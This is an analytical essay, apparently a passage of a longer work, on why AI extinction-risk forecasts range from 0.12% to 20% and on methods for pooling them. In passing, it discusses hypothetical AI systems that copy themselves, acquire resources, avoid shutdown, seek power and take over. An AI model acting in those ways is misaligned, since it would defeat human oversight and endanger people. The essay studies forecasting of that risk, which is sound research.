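AI risk forecasters mostly draw on the same published experiments, well-known arguments and public record of AI progress. Some have private information, for instance from working with unreleased models, but the sceptics and the concerned group don't each have a large body of private evidence supporting their own view.

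If both forecasters have read the same literature, O₀ in the multiplication rule must be the odds that this literature supports, because the shared evidence should also count only once. Suppose an uninformed person should start at 1% and the literature raises this to 5%. Dividing the product of the running pair's odds by the odds for 1% gives a combined probability of 2.9%, but this counts the literature twice. Dividing by the odds for 5% gives 0.57%. Lichtendahl and colleagues find that shared information usually weakens the case for extremizing, and can mean that the combined forecast should be closer to the base rate than the average forecast is.

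To apply the correction to AI risk, a listener must know what odds the literature supports before dividing by them, and that is largely what the two camps disagree about.

The camps' behaviour also counts against the independent-evidence reading. Suppose both had started at 1% and each believed the other had separate, reliable evidence. As soon as they exchanged estimates, both should have moved to 2.9%, even without hearing any arguments. But the camps were still at 0.12% and 20% after long discussions. Either they did not start from the same prior, or they did not accept each other's estimates as sound reports of new evidence.

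A wide spread of estimates does not necessarily mean that the forecasters have separate information, because people who interpret the same evidence differently can be just as far apart. Neyman suspects that forecasts close together should be extremized less, because the forecasters probably know the same things. By that test, estimates as far apart as 0.12% and 20% should be extremized strongly. But if they differ only because the forecasters interpret the same evidence differently, there is no separate information to combine, and any extremizing would be a mistake.

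## What studies show about why the estimates differ

Each explanation for the spread in estimates makes predictions that we can check. If the estimates are noisy measurements of one quantity, people who compare their reasoning should catch some of each other's mistakes and move closer together. Rewording the question should also change their answers. If people differ because each has separate information, the gap should close once they share it. If the estimates come from rival world models, people should be able to learn the other side's arguments thoroughly and still keep their own estimates, and their views on many related questions should be correlated.

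The predictions overlap when a person habitually exaggerates small risks. The habit will probably persist through any amount of discussion, and an observer could mistake it for a world model. But weeks of careful argument should correct careless slips and bring out unshared information.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the study that produced the estimates of 0.12% and 20%. It recruited 22 people because they disagreed strongly about AI risk. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or its risks. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, referred by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours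 on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

Everyone forecast the same narrowly defined event, an existential catastrophe, which meant human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. A future in which AI ran the world and people lived on comfortably would not count.

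| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Gap in log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 |

The gap narrowed by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds. Little of this change came from the discussion, since many participants did not attribute their updates to the project's arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

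Momentary error does not easily explain this result. If every estimate were one shared value plus a fresh error each time, people chosen for their extreme answers would tend to give ordinary answers when asked again, and the two groups would end up with about the same median. Participants could remember their first answers, which would make them somewhat less likely to change them, but they also had dozens of hours to find mistakes.

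Poor engagement doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. In an interview, Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said he sees no evidence that the groups would have agreed if they had spent 1,000 hours instead of 50 to 100 (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

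Such stubbornness is common among scientists who work with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had tried such collaboration reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave an answer too complicated to classify. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory. The lack of movement on AI risk fits the idea that the two sides hold rival theories, but it could also reflect a general reluctance to change one's mind.

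### Looking for evidence that would settle it

The institute also asked participants to look for *cruxes*, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. If the groups disagreed mainly about what AI would do in the next few years, learning the answer to a good crux would bring their estimates much closer together.

The best question the institute found for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic's estimate and a typical concerned participant's from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

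The figure is small partly because the sceptics thought a positive finding very unlikely. According to Karger, they gave it a chance of around 1%, and it would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, a sceptic with those numbers would lower the estimate only to 0.09% if METR found nothing. The rise from 0.1% to 1% would close less than one percentage point of the original gap, but 40% of the gap when measured in log-odds.

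The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Progress on many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI mattered little to either group, though people often bring them up in these debates.

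One crux that mattered to both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is most likely because people would take a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence. This still means that members of a camp partly rely on one another, so their estimates are not independent.

The weak cruxes are evidence against the idea that the groups differ because of short-term expectations, but they leave open whether some evidence could bring the groups together. The institute points out that if a single question could resolve most of the disagreement, people who knew about it would probably disagree less already.

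### Where the groups agreed

The median sceptic saw a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant saw an 88% chance. So the sceptics' low risk estimates did not come from doubting that powerful AI would arrive this century.

The groups also came close to agreeing about the next thousand years. The median sceptic put the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. The set included extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population, and a large fall in human wellbeing. These estimates are 0.44 apart in log-odds, compared with 5.34 for existential catastrophe by 2100.

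Karger infers from this that much of the disagreement is about timing. The groups' other answers support this. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

Timing alone can explain the difference only if the sceptics expect nearly all the danger to come late. If a 30% risk were spread evenly over a thousand years, about 2.7% of it would fall before 2100, more than 20 times the sceptics' figure of 0.12%. The rest of the difference could come from danger that starts centuries from now, from the wider set of outcomes, or from both. The deadline and the set of outcomes changed together in the question, so we can't separate their effects using these medians.

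### From assumptions to numbers

The institute traced the disagreement about this century to four issues:

- how soon AI will far exceed human abilities in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every living human would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

Moderate differences on each issue can produce the whole gap. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, and the concerned forecaster gives each a 67% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The probability of catastrophe is then 20%. A sceptic who gives each step 18.6% gets 0.12%. A 3.6-fold difference at each step becomes a 167-fold difference overall.

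Differences of about a factor of 3.6 at each of the four steps multiply to a factor of 167 only if they all point the same way. If two people's differences were typically that large but unrelated, some would cancel out, and their totals would typically differ by a factor of about 13. A gap of 167 is much easier to explain if a person's answers are related, so that somebody who expects rapid progress also expects dangerous goals and a weak response.

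The institute found differences in general outlook that could explain this connection, because they would affect a person's answers to all four questions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned group tended to start from the fact that humans, a more intelligent species, wiped out large mammals on most continents when they arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

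Personality may also explain some of the gap. The sceptics spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and answered emails more readily, so the institute suggests they may have been more conscientious. Discussion would not remove a difference in temperament either.

### Do the beliefs go together elsewhere?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for patterns of opinion in a broader group of AI experts than the collaboration, which cannot show such patterns among experts generally. P(doom) is informal shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published machine learning papers, and 111 (10%) took part. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly."

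Field describes two outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives for control and self-preservation and want researchers to give catastrophic risks more attention.

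The clusters are groups of statements, not people. Field drew a link between two statements if people's answers to them had a correlation of at least 0.25. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. A population spread smoothly from unworried to very worried would also produce such links. Many respondents did not belong wholly to either outlook. Of those surveyed, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

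Average responses differed widely between professions on some statements. On a five-point scale, academics averaged 3.27 and industry staff 3.57 for the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, while safety researchers averaged 1.57. But safety researchers were only about 9% of the sample, or around ten people, and most had probably taken part in the same fellowship programme, which Field had contacted.

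Field also found some support for the idea that estimates differ because people have different information. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with safety research. 63% of all respondents had never heard of, or had only heard of, *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Not having read the arguments might make people worry less, but people who aren't worried might also be less likely to read them. In the collaboration, sceptics who could explain the arguments well still put the risk near 0.1%, so unfamiliarity can't explain that gap. It may explain part of the difference between safety specialists and other researchers.

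Another approach is to analyze the arguments people make in public. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to extract claims about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews. They identified 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, compared almost every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, and found where the two sides' premises contradicted each other.

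The table shows which kinds of premise caused the disagreements. The "expected" column gives the share each kind would have if people disagreed equally often about every kind of premise.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| How causes lead to effects | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is desirable | 11.1% | 16.6% |

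Disagreements about facts were half as common as expected. If the two sides differed mainly because each had information the other lacked, we would expect these disagreements to be more common. The results could partly reflect the method, since language models sorted the disagreements, but the same method gave a different pattern for arguments about AI companions. In those arguments, values caused about a third of the disagreement, and forecasts caused no more than expected.

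Koçak and colleagues compared Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and sceptic, with Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher who considers catastrophe almost certain. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually while people develop countermeasures and well-behaved AI systems defend against bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling superintelligence permanently would be like building a perpetual motion machine, and that an existential failure leaves no second chance. Most of their disagreements followed from their different views on whether capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up.

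Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that a speaker's public arguments may not be what produced their estimate, since a person could settle on a number by instinct and find reasons for it later. But the Forecasting Research Institute reached a conclusion similar to theirs by bringing opponents together for weeks. One of its sceptics wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, which suggests that the two sides disagreed more about the size of the risk than about how much it matters.

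### Forecasting skill has not picked a side

If one group were worse at forecasting, it should also score worse on short-term questions. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 resolved questions out of the 172 in its 2022 tournament. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields also had nearly identical scores.

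Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across this result and three benchmark scores, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Faster AI progress than expected would affect all four results, so they provide much less evidence than four independent results would.

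They also test only part of the disagreement. In the 2023 collaboration, both groups expected powerful AI by 2100. A sceptic could have been wrong about the Olympiad and still be right that society will respond well or that killing everyone is very hard.

The lack of a correlation is consistent with both explanations. If rival world models lead to similar predictions for the next few years, accuracy over that period won't show which model is right. If forecasters are instead making noisy estimates of the same quantity, better forecasters would make smaller errors, so their estimates would lie closer together, but their median would be the same as everyone else's if the errors were symmetrical. The finding rules out little except that one side consists of obviously poor forecasters.

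The same results do show that individual forecasts contain errors that cancel out when forecasts are combined. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance. The questions were short-term, so people could draw on trends and past events, and there is no reason to expect estimates of extinction risk to be more precise.

### A factor of 600,000 from the question's format

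The most striking evidence of error comes from an experiment on the general public. The institute asked 912 college graduates for their estimates in percentages, and their median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up survey, it gave members of the same sample examples of unlikely events, including a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million.

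The first figure is 600,000 times the second. They are 13.3 apart in log-odds, about two and a half times the distance between 0.12% and 20%. Nobody had learned anything about AI that could justify such a change. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we don't know how much each contributed to the difference.

titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* (2026), attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay near whatever number one has just seen or thought of. "1 in X" brings lotteries and lightning to mind. Percentages may pull people the other way, because the ones we use in everyday life are nearly always between 1 and 100. A person who thinks an event is extremely unlikely may write 1% because it looks like the smallest normal answer. Karger likewise says that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts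 of very unlikely events.

This experiment doesn't directly explain the gap between the camps, because sceptics and concerned participants answered the same questions in the same study, whereas the format effect appeared when the question changed. AI experts and superforecasters may also be less sensitive to format than the public is. But the result makes it hard to trust the absolute level of anyone's estimate.

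### Other ways to go wrong

titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, lists seven other reasons for the wide spread of estimates. Three concern the lack of good data. People have to make up at least some of the numbers behind any estimate. Existing data are seldom informative about extinction. And there is no natural limit on how wrong a person can be. Somebody guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it has more than 10,000 people and fewer than 20 billion, but a probability can be as low as one in a trillion or lower still.

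Terrorism shows how little even extensive data can help in estimating extinction risk. Researchers have recorded the deaths in over 13,000 attacks and found a regular pattern in which deadlier attacks are rarer. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. But the extension goes seven orders of magnitude beyond the data, and a slight departure from the pattern over that range could lower the estimate by a factor of 1,000 or more. Forecasters have no comparable record for advanced AI.

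People can also overestimate a risk by trying to be humble. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption within 50 years, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%, some 700 times lower. A person unfamiliar with AI might put the risk at 5% for the same reason.

Multiplying the probabilities of several uncertain steps compounds any errors in them. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver assumed that Trump had to survive six stages, with a 50% chance at each. The likely mistake was keeping the chance at 50% for the later stages, because a candidate who had survived the earlier ones was probably strong enough to survive the rest. Someone forecasting AI risk can make the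 same mistake by multiplying many small probabilities, or err in the other direction by treating each step as nearly inevitable.

The remaining two reasons are psychological biases and groupthink. Films about killer robots may make catastrophe seem more likely, while the habit of expecting tomorrow to resemble today may make it seem less likely. In groupthink, a respected person guesses 5%, for example, others adjust their guesses towards it, and 5% soon looks like a moderate consensus. If the first person had said 0.1%, that might have become the consensus instead.

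Averaging estimates can reduce the errors people make separately, but not those they share because they answered in the same format or followed the same respected figure. Groupthink could even create two camps whose world models don't differ, if each community had copied its own first guess. The institute found linked beliefs, which make groupthink less likely to be the full explanation, but people who copy a number may also copy the arguments that came with it.

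Some forecasters say they are guessing. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who puts the risk at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone giving such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports. His range spans only 0.8 in log-odds, which greatly understates how far off the estimate could be if it is a wild guess.

Errors can also enter when sources repeat an estimate. Field gives Yampolskiy's estimate as 99%, Grey and Segerie give it as 99.9%, and Axios gives it as 99.99%. Yampolskiy may have said all three at different times. Most readers would take each figure to mean "almost certain", but the lowest and highest are 4.6 apart in log-odds, almost as far apart as the sceptical and concerned camps. If Yampolskiy were included in a log-odds pool, the result would depend heavily on which figure was used.

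### People answering different questions

Some of the spread comes from people estimating different things rather than disagreeing. The surveys compared earlier asked about different outcomes, and well-known people also use "doom" to mean different outcomes. Grey and Segerie point out that many estimates of doom don't specify a deadline.

Estimates can differ enormously because they cover different periods. Suppose two people both think that the chance of catastrophe is 1% in each year, given that it hasn't already happened. If one is asked about the next decade and the other about the next thousand years, the first would say 9.6% and the second more than 99.9%. They would seem to disagree even though their views are identical. Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can guarantee *permanent* safety also supports a much higher estimate over an unlimited period than over ten years.

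Estimates also depend on which outcome is being forecast. A reader who commented on the institute's announcement broadly shared the concerned group's probabilities for extremely bad outcomes, but thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely. A 20% chance of an extremely bad outcome, for example, would then mean about a 4% chance of extinction.

The clearest real example comes from the institute's sceptics, whose median was 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100 and 30% for the wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years. The second figure is 250 times the first, so changing the question moved the sceptics' median by more than the gap between them and the concerned group.

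People answering different questions can explain much of the variation in published lists of P(doom), and it makes any average of such a list hard to interpret, whether the average uses probabilities or log-odds. It can't explain the gap in the collaboration, because both groups used the same written definition.

### What the camps argue now

By the autumn of 2026, people in the concerned camp were warning of danger much sooner than 2100. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10%. Hubinger's reason was that there is still no plan for aligning superintelligence and that Anthropic is not clearly on track to find one. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control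 very soon. Grey and Segerie had already listed Christiano at 46%, so this looks more like a change within the concerned camp than a move into it.

Sceptics reject different steps in the argument. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually, but doubts that machines will try to take over any time soon. He thinks that people who predict extinction have never explained convincingly how an AI would kill everyone, and accuses them of ignoring how wars work and underestimating humanity. His position is close to that of the 2023 sceptics, who expected powerful AI but thought that killing every human would be difficult.

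Other sceptics place the obstacle earlier. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a new species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will adapt much more slowly, which will limit the speed of social change.

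Kapoor and colleagues sort views by two questions: how transformative AI could be, and how much institutions and other bottlenecks will slow its effects. People they call technological determinists expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. Others treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to adapt to them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously, and want institutions to change.

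On this chart, many AI company leaders belong with some of the industry's fiercest critics. Both groups expect superintelligence to transform society regardless of its institutions, but some of the leaders expect a century of progress in a few years, while the critics fear disaster. Two people can share much of a world model and still reach very different estimates of the risk if they disagree about whether people can control the AI. Koçak and colleagues catalogued 70 causal mechanisms in the arguments about existential risk. "Sceptical" and "concerned" are convenient labels, but each covers a group of related models.

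The camps' world models can also lead to different predictions about the near future. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer AI models. If agents produce good open-ended research, that would weaken one reason to expect gradual change, but it would not show whether the agents were safe.

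People sometimes move towards the other side. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to argue that AI would need to want to kill us, and that it was far from clear that AI had wants. After reading more about the subject, Gowers came to see these objections as the kind that specialists had answered long ago. Gowers wrote *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) to persuade readers to take the problem more seriously, but is too uncertain to defend any particular estimate.

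Gowers had largely avoided the subject before, as had many of the newcomers in the Harvard audience who raised their estimates after hearing Soares speak. The participants in the institute's collaboration already knew the arguments well and hardly changed their estimates. These cases suggest that information changes people's views most when they first encounter the debate, and that further discussion has much less effect once they have a developed view. However, one mathematician and a small audience are weak evidence, and AI was changing quickly while Gowers was reading, which may also have influenced him.

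### Between the camps and within them

These studies suggest that different world models explain most of the gap between the camps, and that noise explains much of the spread within each camp. How much each cause contributes to the total spread depends on who takes part.

When two groups are the same size, the variance of all their estimates is the average variance within the groups plus the square of half the gap between their centres. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had a standard deviation of about 1.95 in log-odds, or a factor of seven in the odds, which gives a variance of 3.8. If the spread within each of the collaboration's groups was similar, the gap of 5.34 in log-odds between them would account for about 65% of the total variance.

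The tournament's superforecasters had a median of 0.38% and its AI experts had a median of 3%, a difference of only 2.1 in log-odds. If each group had the same spread, the difference between groups would account for about 22% of the variance. The superforecasters had a wider spread than this assumes, so the true share is probably lower.

Some of the variation within a camp reflects real disagreement rather than noise. The institute found that members of each group disagreed about which dangers were most likely, and the current sceptics give quite different reasons for being sceptical. Differences in world models may not explain the whole gap between camps. Temperament, trusted peers and an early estimate that everybody copied could all push a whole camp in one direction, and eight weeks of argument might not remove any of these influences.

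Researchers could help separate these causes by asking both camps for estimates as percentages and as "1 in X", with the same examples in each format. If everyone's answers were lower by a similar amount in log-odds in the "1 in X" format, the format would affect the level of the estimates but not the disagreement. If the concerned group's answers fell much further than the sceptics', some of the apparent clash of world models would come from the numbers people find natural to use.

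## Estimates that already take other views into account

Most forecasters adjust the estimate their world model implies to allow for the chance that the model is wrong and for what other informed people think. An estimate that includes these adjustments is called an *all-things-considered view*.

Jaime Sevilla had recommended the log-odds pool as the default, but after Toby Ord and others objected, he suggested a compromise. He proposed using the arithmetic pool to combine models whose assumptions exclude one another, and the log-odds pool to combine experts' all-considered views. For example, a forecaster might estimate the probability that AI will transform society by a given date, first assuming that it comes from methods like today's and then assuming that it comes from emulated minds. Sevilla would average these two probabilities arithmetically.

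Sevilla sums up the compromise by saying that averaging probabilities works for hedgehogs and the geometric mean works for foxes. The terms come from an old Greek saying that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. A hedgehog forecaster reasons from a single theory, so the estimate is only as good as that theory. A fox draws on many theories and has already weighed them against one another.

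Sevilla admitted that the argument for foxes was poor because it rested on intuition, and was less confident about it after the exchange with Ord. A reader later asked how to tell the two cases apart, since assumptions can overlap and a person's judgement is itself a kind of model. Sevilla tentatively answered that log-odds averaging works better when forecasters draw on independent sources of information. But independent evidence should be added up rather than averaged, so this answer doesn't establish that log-odds averaging is right for foxes.

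### How a small concession changes the result

To test the compromise, suppose two forecasters each begin by relying on a single model. One reports the 0.12% that the sceptical model implies, and the other reports the 20% that the concerned model implies. If each then gives the other's model a 10% chance of being right and applies the law of total probability, the sceptic's estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, and the concerned forecaster's becomes about 18.0%.

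| Chance conceded to the other model | Estimates | Arithmetic pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12% and 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 0.32% and 19.8% | 10.1% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 2.1% and 18.0% | 10.1% | 6.4% |
| 25% | 5.1% and 15.0% | 10.1% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 10.1% and 10.1% | 10.1% | 10.1% |

The arithmetic pool stays the same because the sceptic's estimate rises by as much as the concerned forecaster's falls. The log-odds pool rises, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

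Sevilla's compromise therefore gives strange results here. While the two are hedgehogs, it uses the arithmetic pool, which gives 10.1%. If each assigns a 1% chance to the other's model, they become foxes, and the pooled estimate drops to 2.7%. As they give each other's models more weight, it rises back towards 10.1%.

A defender of log-odds pooling could reply that foxes may adjust their estimates in log-odds rather than in probability. If each forecaster moves a tenth of the way towards the other in log-odds, their estimates become 0.20% and 12.8%. The log-odds pool is still 1.7%, but the arithmetic pool falls to 6.5%. Each pool stays the same only when the forecasters have adjusted their estimates on the scale it averages.

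A listener therefore needs to know why the forecasters adjusted their estimates before choosing how to pool them. Someone who thinks a rival model might be right should adjust in probabilities, while someone who thinks both camps are misreading one quantity has a reason to adjust in log-odds. Sevilla similarly says the ideal method would calculate the probability of the event given everybody's estimates. That requires knowing how each person arrived at theirs, which Sevilla thinks we seldom do.

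A sceptic who gives the concerned model a 1% chance of being right, and accepts that it implies a 20% risk, must put the overall risk at 0.2% or more. By the same arithmetic, a sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% after taking both models into account can give the concerned model at most a 0.6% chance. Anyone who ends at 0.12% after weeks of discussion is therefore either still relying on one model or has weighed both and thinks the other side's is almost certainly wrong.

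### Disagreement about the weights

Now suppose two people accept the same two world models. The dangerous model implies a risk of h and the safe model a lower risk of l. The two people differ only in w, the weight they give the dangerous model, and each reports

wh + (1 − w)l

If their weights are w₁ and w₂, the average of their reports is

½(w₁ + w₂)h + [1 − ½(w₁ + w₂)]l

Averaging the two reports gives the same result as averaging the weights w₁ and w₂. The two people already agree on what each model implies, so the remaining question is whether their weights are rival hypotheses, noisy readings or independent evidence.

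Reports of 0.12% and 20% could arise this way if the dangerous model implied a risk of 40% and the safe model a risk of 0.02%. The sceptic would then give the dangerous model a weight of 0.25%, or one in 400, and the concerned forecaster would give it about 50%. The listener's result depends on how they combine these weights:

| Method of combining the weights | Weight on the dangerous model | Risk of catastrophe |
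|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic pool | 25.1% | 10.1% |
| Log-odds pool | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| Multiplying the odds, from a prior of 50% | 0.25% | 0.12% |

The arithmetic pool is appropriate if one of the two people is a good judge of world models and the listener can't tell which. If both people's weights are noisy readings of the weight an ideal reasoner would give, the log-odds pool estimates that weight. Multiplying the odds is appropriate if each person has independent evidence and both started at 50%.

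Even if the weights are noisy readings, that doesn't justify pooling the reported risks in log-odds, because errors that balance out in the weights don't balance out in the risks. Suppose the models imply risks of 0.12% and 20%, and two people give the dangerous model weights of 10% and 90%. These weights are equally far from 50% in log-odds, so pooling them gives a weight of 50% and a risk of 10.1%. Pooling the two people's reported risks in log-odds gives only 6.4%.

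Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) study a two-step method of this kind in *Jeffrey Pooling*. A person first combines their opinion about one claim with somebody else's, then works out what the result implies for their other opinions. Here the claim would be that the dangerous model is right. Pettigrew and Weisberg argue that when the other people are equally well informed and competent, the order in which the person hears from them shouldn't matter.

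Splitting the difference fails this test. Someone who averages their estimate of 40% with one of 80% and then with one of 20% moves to 60% and back to 40%. In the reverse order, they move to 30% and then to 55%. Averaging in log-odds has the same problem. Given some further conditions, such as that two opinions of 50% should combine to 50%, Upco, which multiplies the odds, is the only rule that always passes. It combines 40% and 80% into 73%.

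This method, shown in the last row of the table, leaves the risk at the sceptic's 0.12% because it treats the concerned forecaster's weight of 50% as no evidence either way. A listener can also avoid the problem of order by averaging everyone's opinions at once, so the argument counts mainly against averaging them one at a time.

### A better argument for foxes, and its limits

Upco has its own problem when people have already exchanged opinions. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg describe two people who each toss the same coin privately, combine their opinions about its bias, then toss and combine again. One sees heads then tails, and the other sees tails twice. Upco counts the first round of tosses twice, so they end up as if they had seen two heads in six tosses instead of one in four.

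Geometric pooling avoids this. It gets the proportion of heads right but treats the evidence as weaker than it is. With two people, the result is the same as seeing half as many tosses with the same overall proportion of heads. This is a better argument for using geometric pooling with foxes than Sevilla's intuition, since foxes' opinions already include some of one another's evidence.

However, the argument concerns pooling opinions about the coin's bias, not predictions of the next toss. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that pooling two people's opinions about the bias geometrically gives the same prediction as averaging their predictions arithmetically, if both have seen the same number of tosses and started with the same beta distribution as their prior.

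To see how much this matters for a rare event, suppose two people initially think that every possible proportion of black balls in an urn is equally likely. Each draws a ball 100 times, putting it back each time. One draws 20 black balls and estimates a 20.6% chance that the next ball is black. The other draws none and estimates 1.0%. Geometrically pooling their probability distributions over the proportion is equivalent to having seen 10 black balls in 100 draws, which gives 10.8%, the arithmetic average of their predictions. Pooling the predictions themselves in log-odds gives 4.8%. Someone who had seen all 200 draws would estimate 10.4%.

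The match between the two methods depends on a smooth range of possible proportions. With only two world models, pooling the weights in log-odds gave a risk of 1.9%, far below the arithmetic figure of 10.1%. A good argument for geometric pooling can therefore support a high or a low estimate of AI risk, depending on what the forecasters are uncertain about.

### A model that uses both readings

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk from power-seeking AI by multiplying the probabilities of six steps. The first is that such AI becomes feasible to build by 2070, and the last is that an AI takeover destroys humanity's potential. His estimate was about 5%. Open Philanthropy then asked other researchers for their probabilities for each step.

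In 2023 the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model, described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. For each step, the model fits one normal curve in log-odds to the reviewers' answers. This treats the answers as draws from a single population, which resembles the noisy-readings view.

The model also lets users give different weights to each reviewer and to *outside views*, as someone would for rival hypotheses. Outside views compare AI with other cases, such as new species displacing old ones or past predictions of disaster, instead of working through the steps. A user might give Carlsmith's argument three times the weight of the outside views. Participants in a workshop on the model suggested equal weights. If the argument implied a 5% risk and the outside views 1%, the weighted average would be 4% at three to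 one and 3% with equal weights.

The project treats the fitted curves as *meta-uncertainty*, meaning the variation in expert opinion or a person's uncertainty about their own degree of belief. The curves look like a noise model, but the project does not treat the reviewers as measuring a probability that exists in the world. The width of a curve indicates how much new information might change someone's mind. For making decisions, the project recommends replacing the distribution with its arithmetic mean.

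Using the mean rather than the median has a large effect. Widening all six curves, starting from Carlsmith's 5%, lowers the median risk to about 0.75% but barely changes the mean. Froolow, a pseudonymous writer, had earlier found that adding uncertainty to the six steps seemed to reduce the risk, which the project calls an illusion.

A simpler example shows why. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other. The four equally likely values for the total risk are then 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9% and their log-odds pool is 12.5%, but their mean is 25%, the same as if each step had a 50% chance.

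The effect reverses if *survival* requires two steps with the same uncertain probabilities. The mean risk is then 75%, but the median rises to 91%. With the median, but not the mean, being less sure about each step would therefore make the world seem safer or more dangerous depending on whether somebody had listed the requirements for catastrophe or for survival.

For some other questions, uncertainty does change the estimate. For example, the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy is the probability that the number of other civilisations is below one. Being less sure about the factors that determine that number raises this probability.

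The model treats uncertainty about each step as independent, a weakness that matters for the two camps. The project acknowledges that the uncertainties are probably related. In the two-step example, if both steps always have the same probability, the total is either 1% or 81%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%. The reviewers' median is 9.15%, but the model's combined curve puts half of experts below 1%, probably in part because it treats each reviewer's six answers as unrelated.

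### Which claims to combine first

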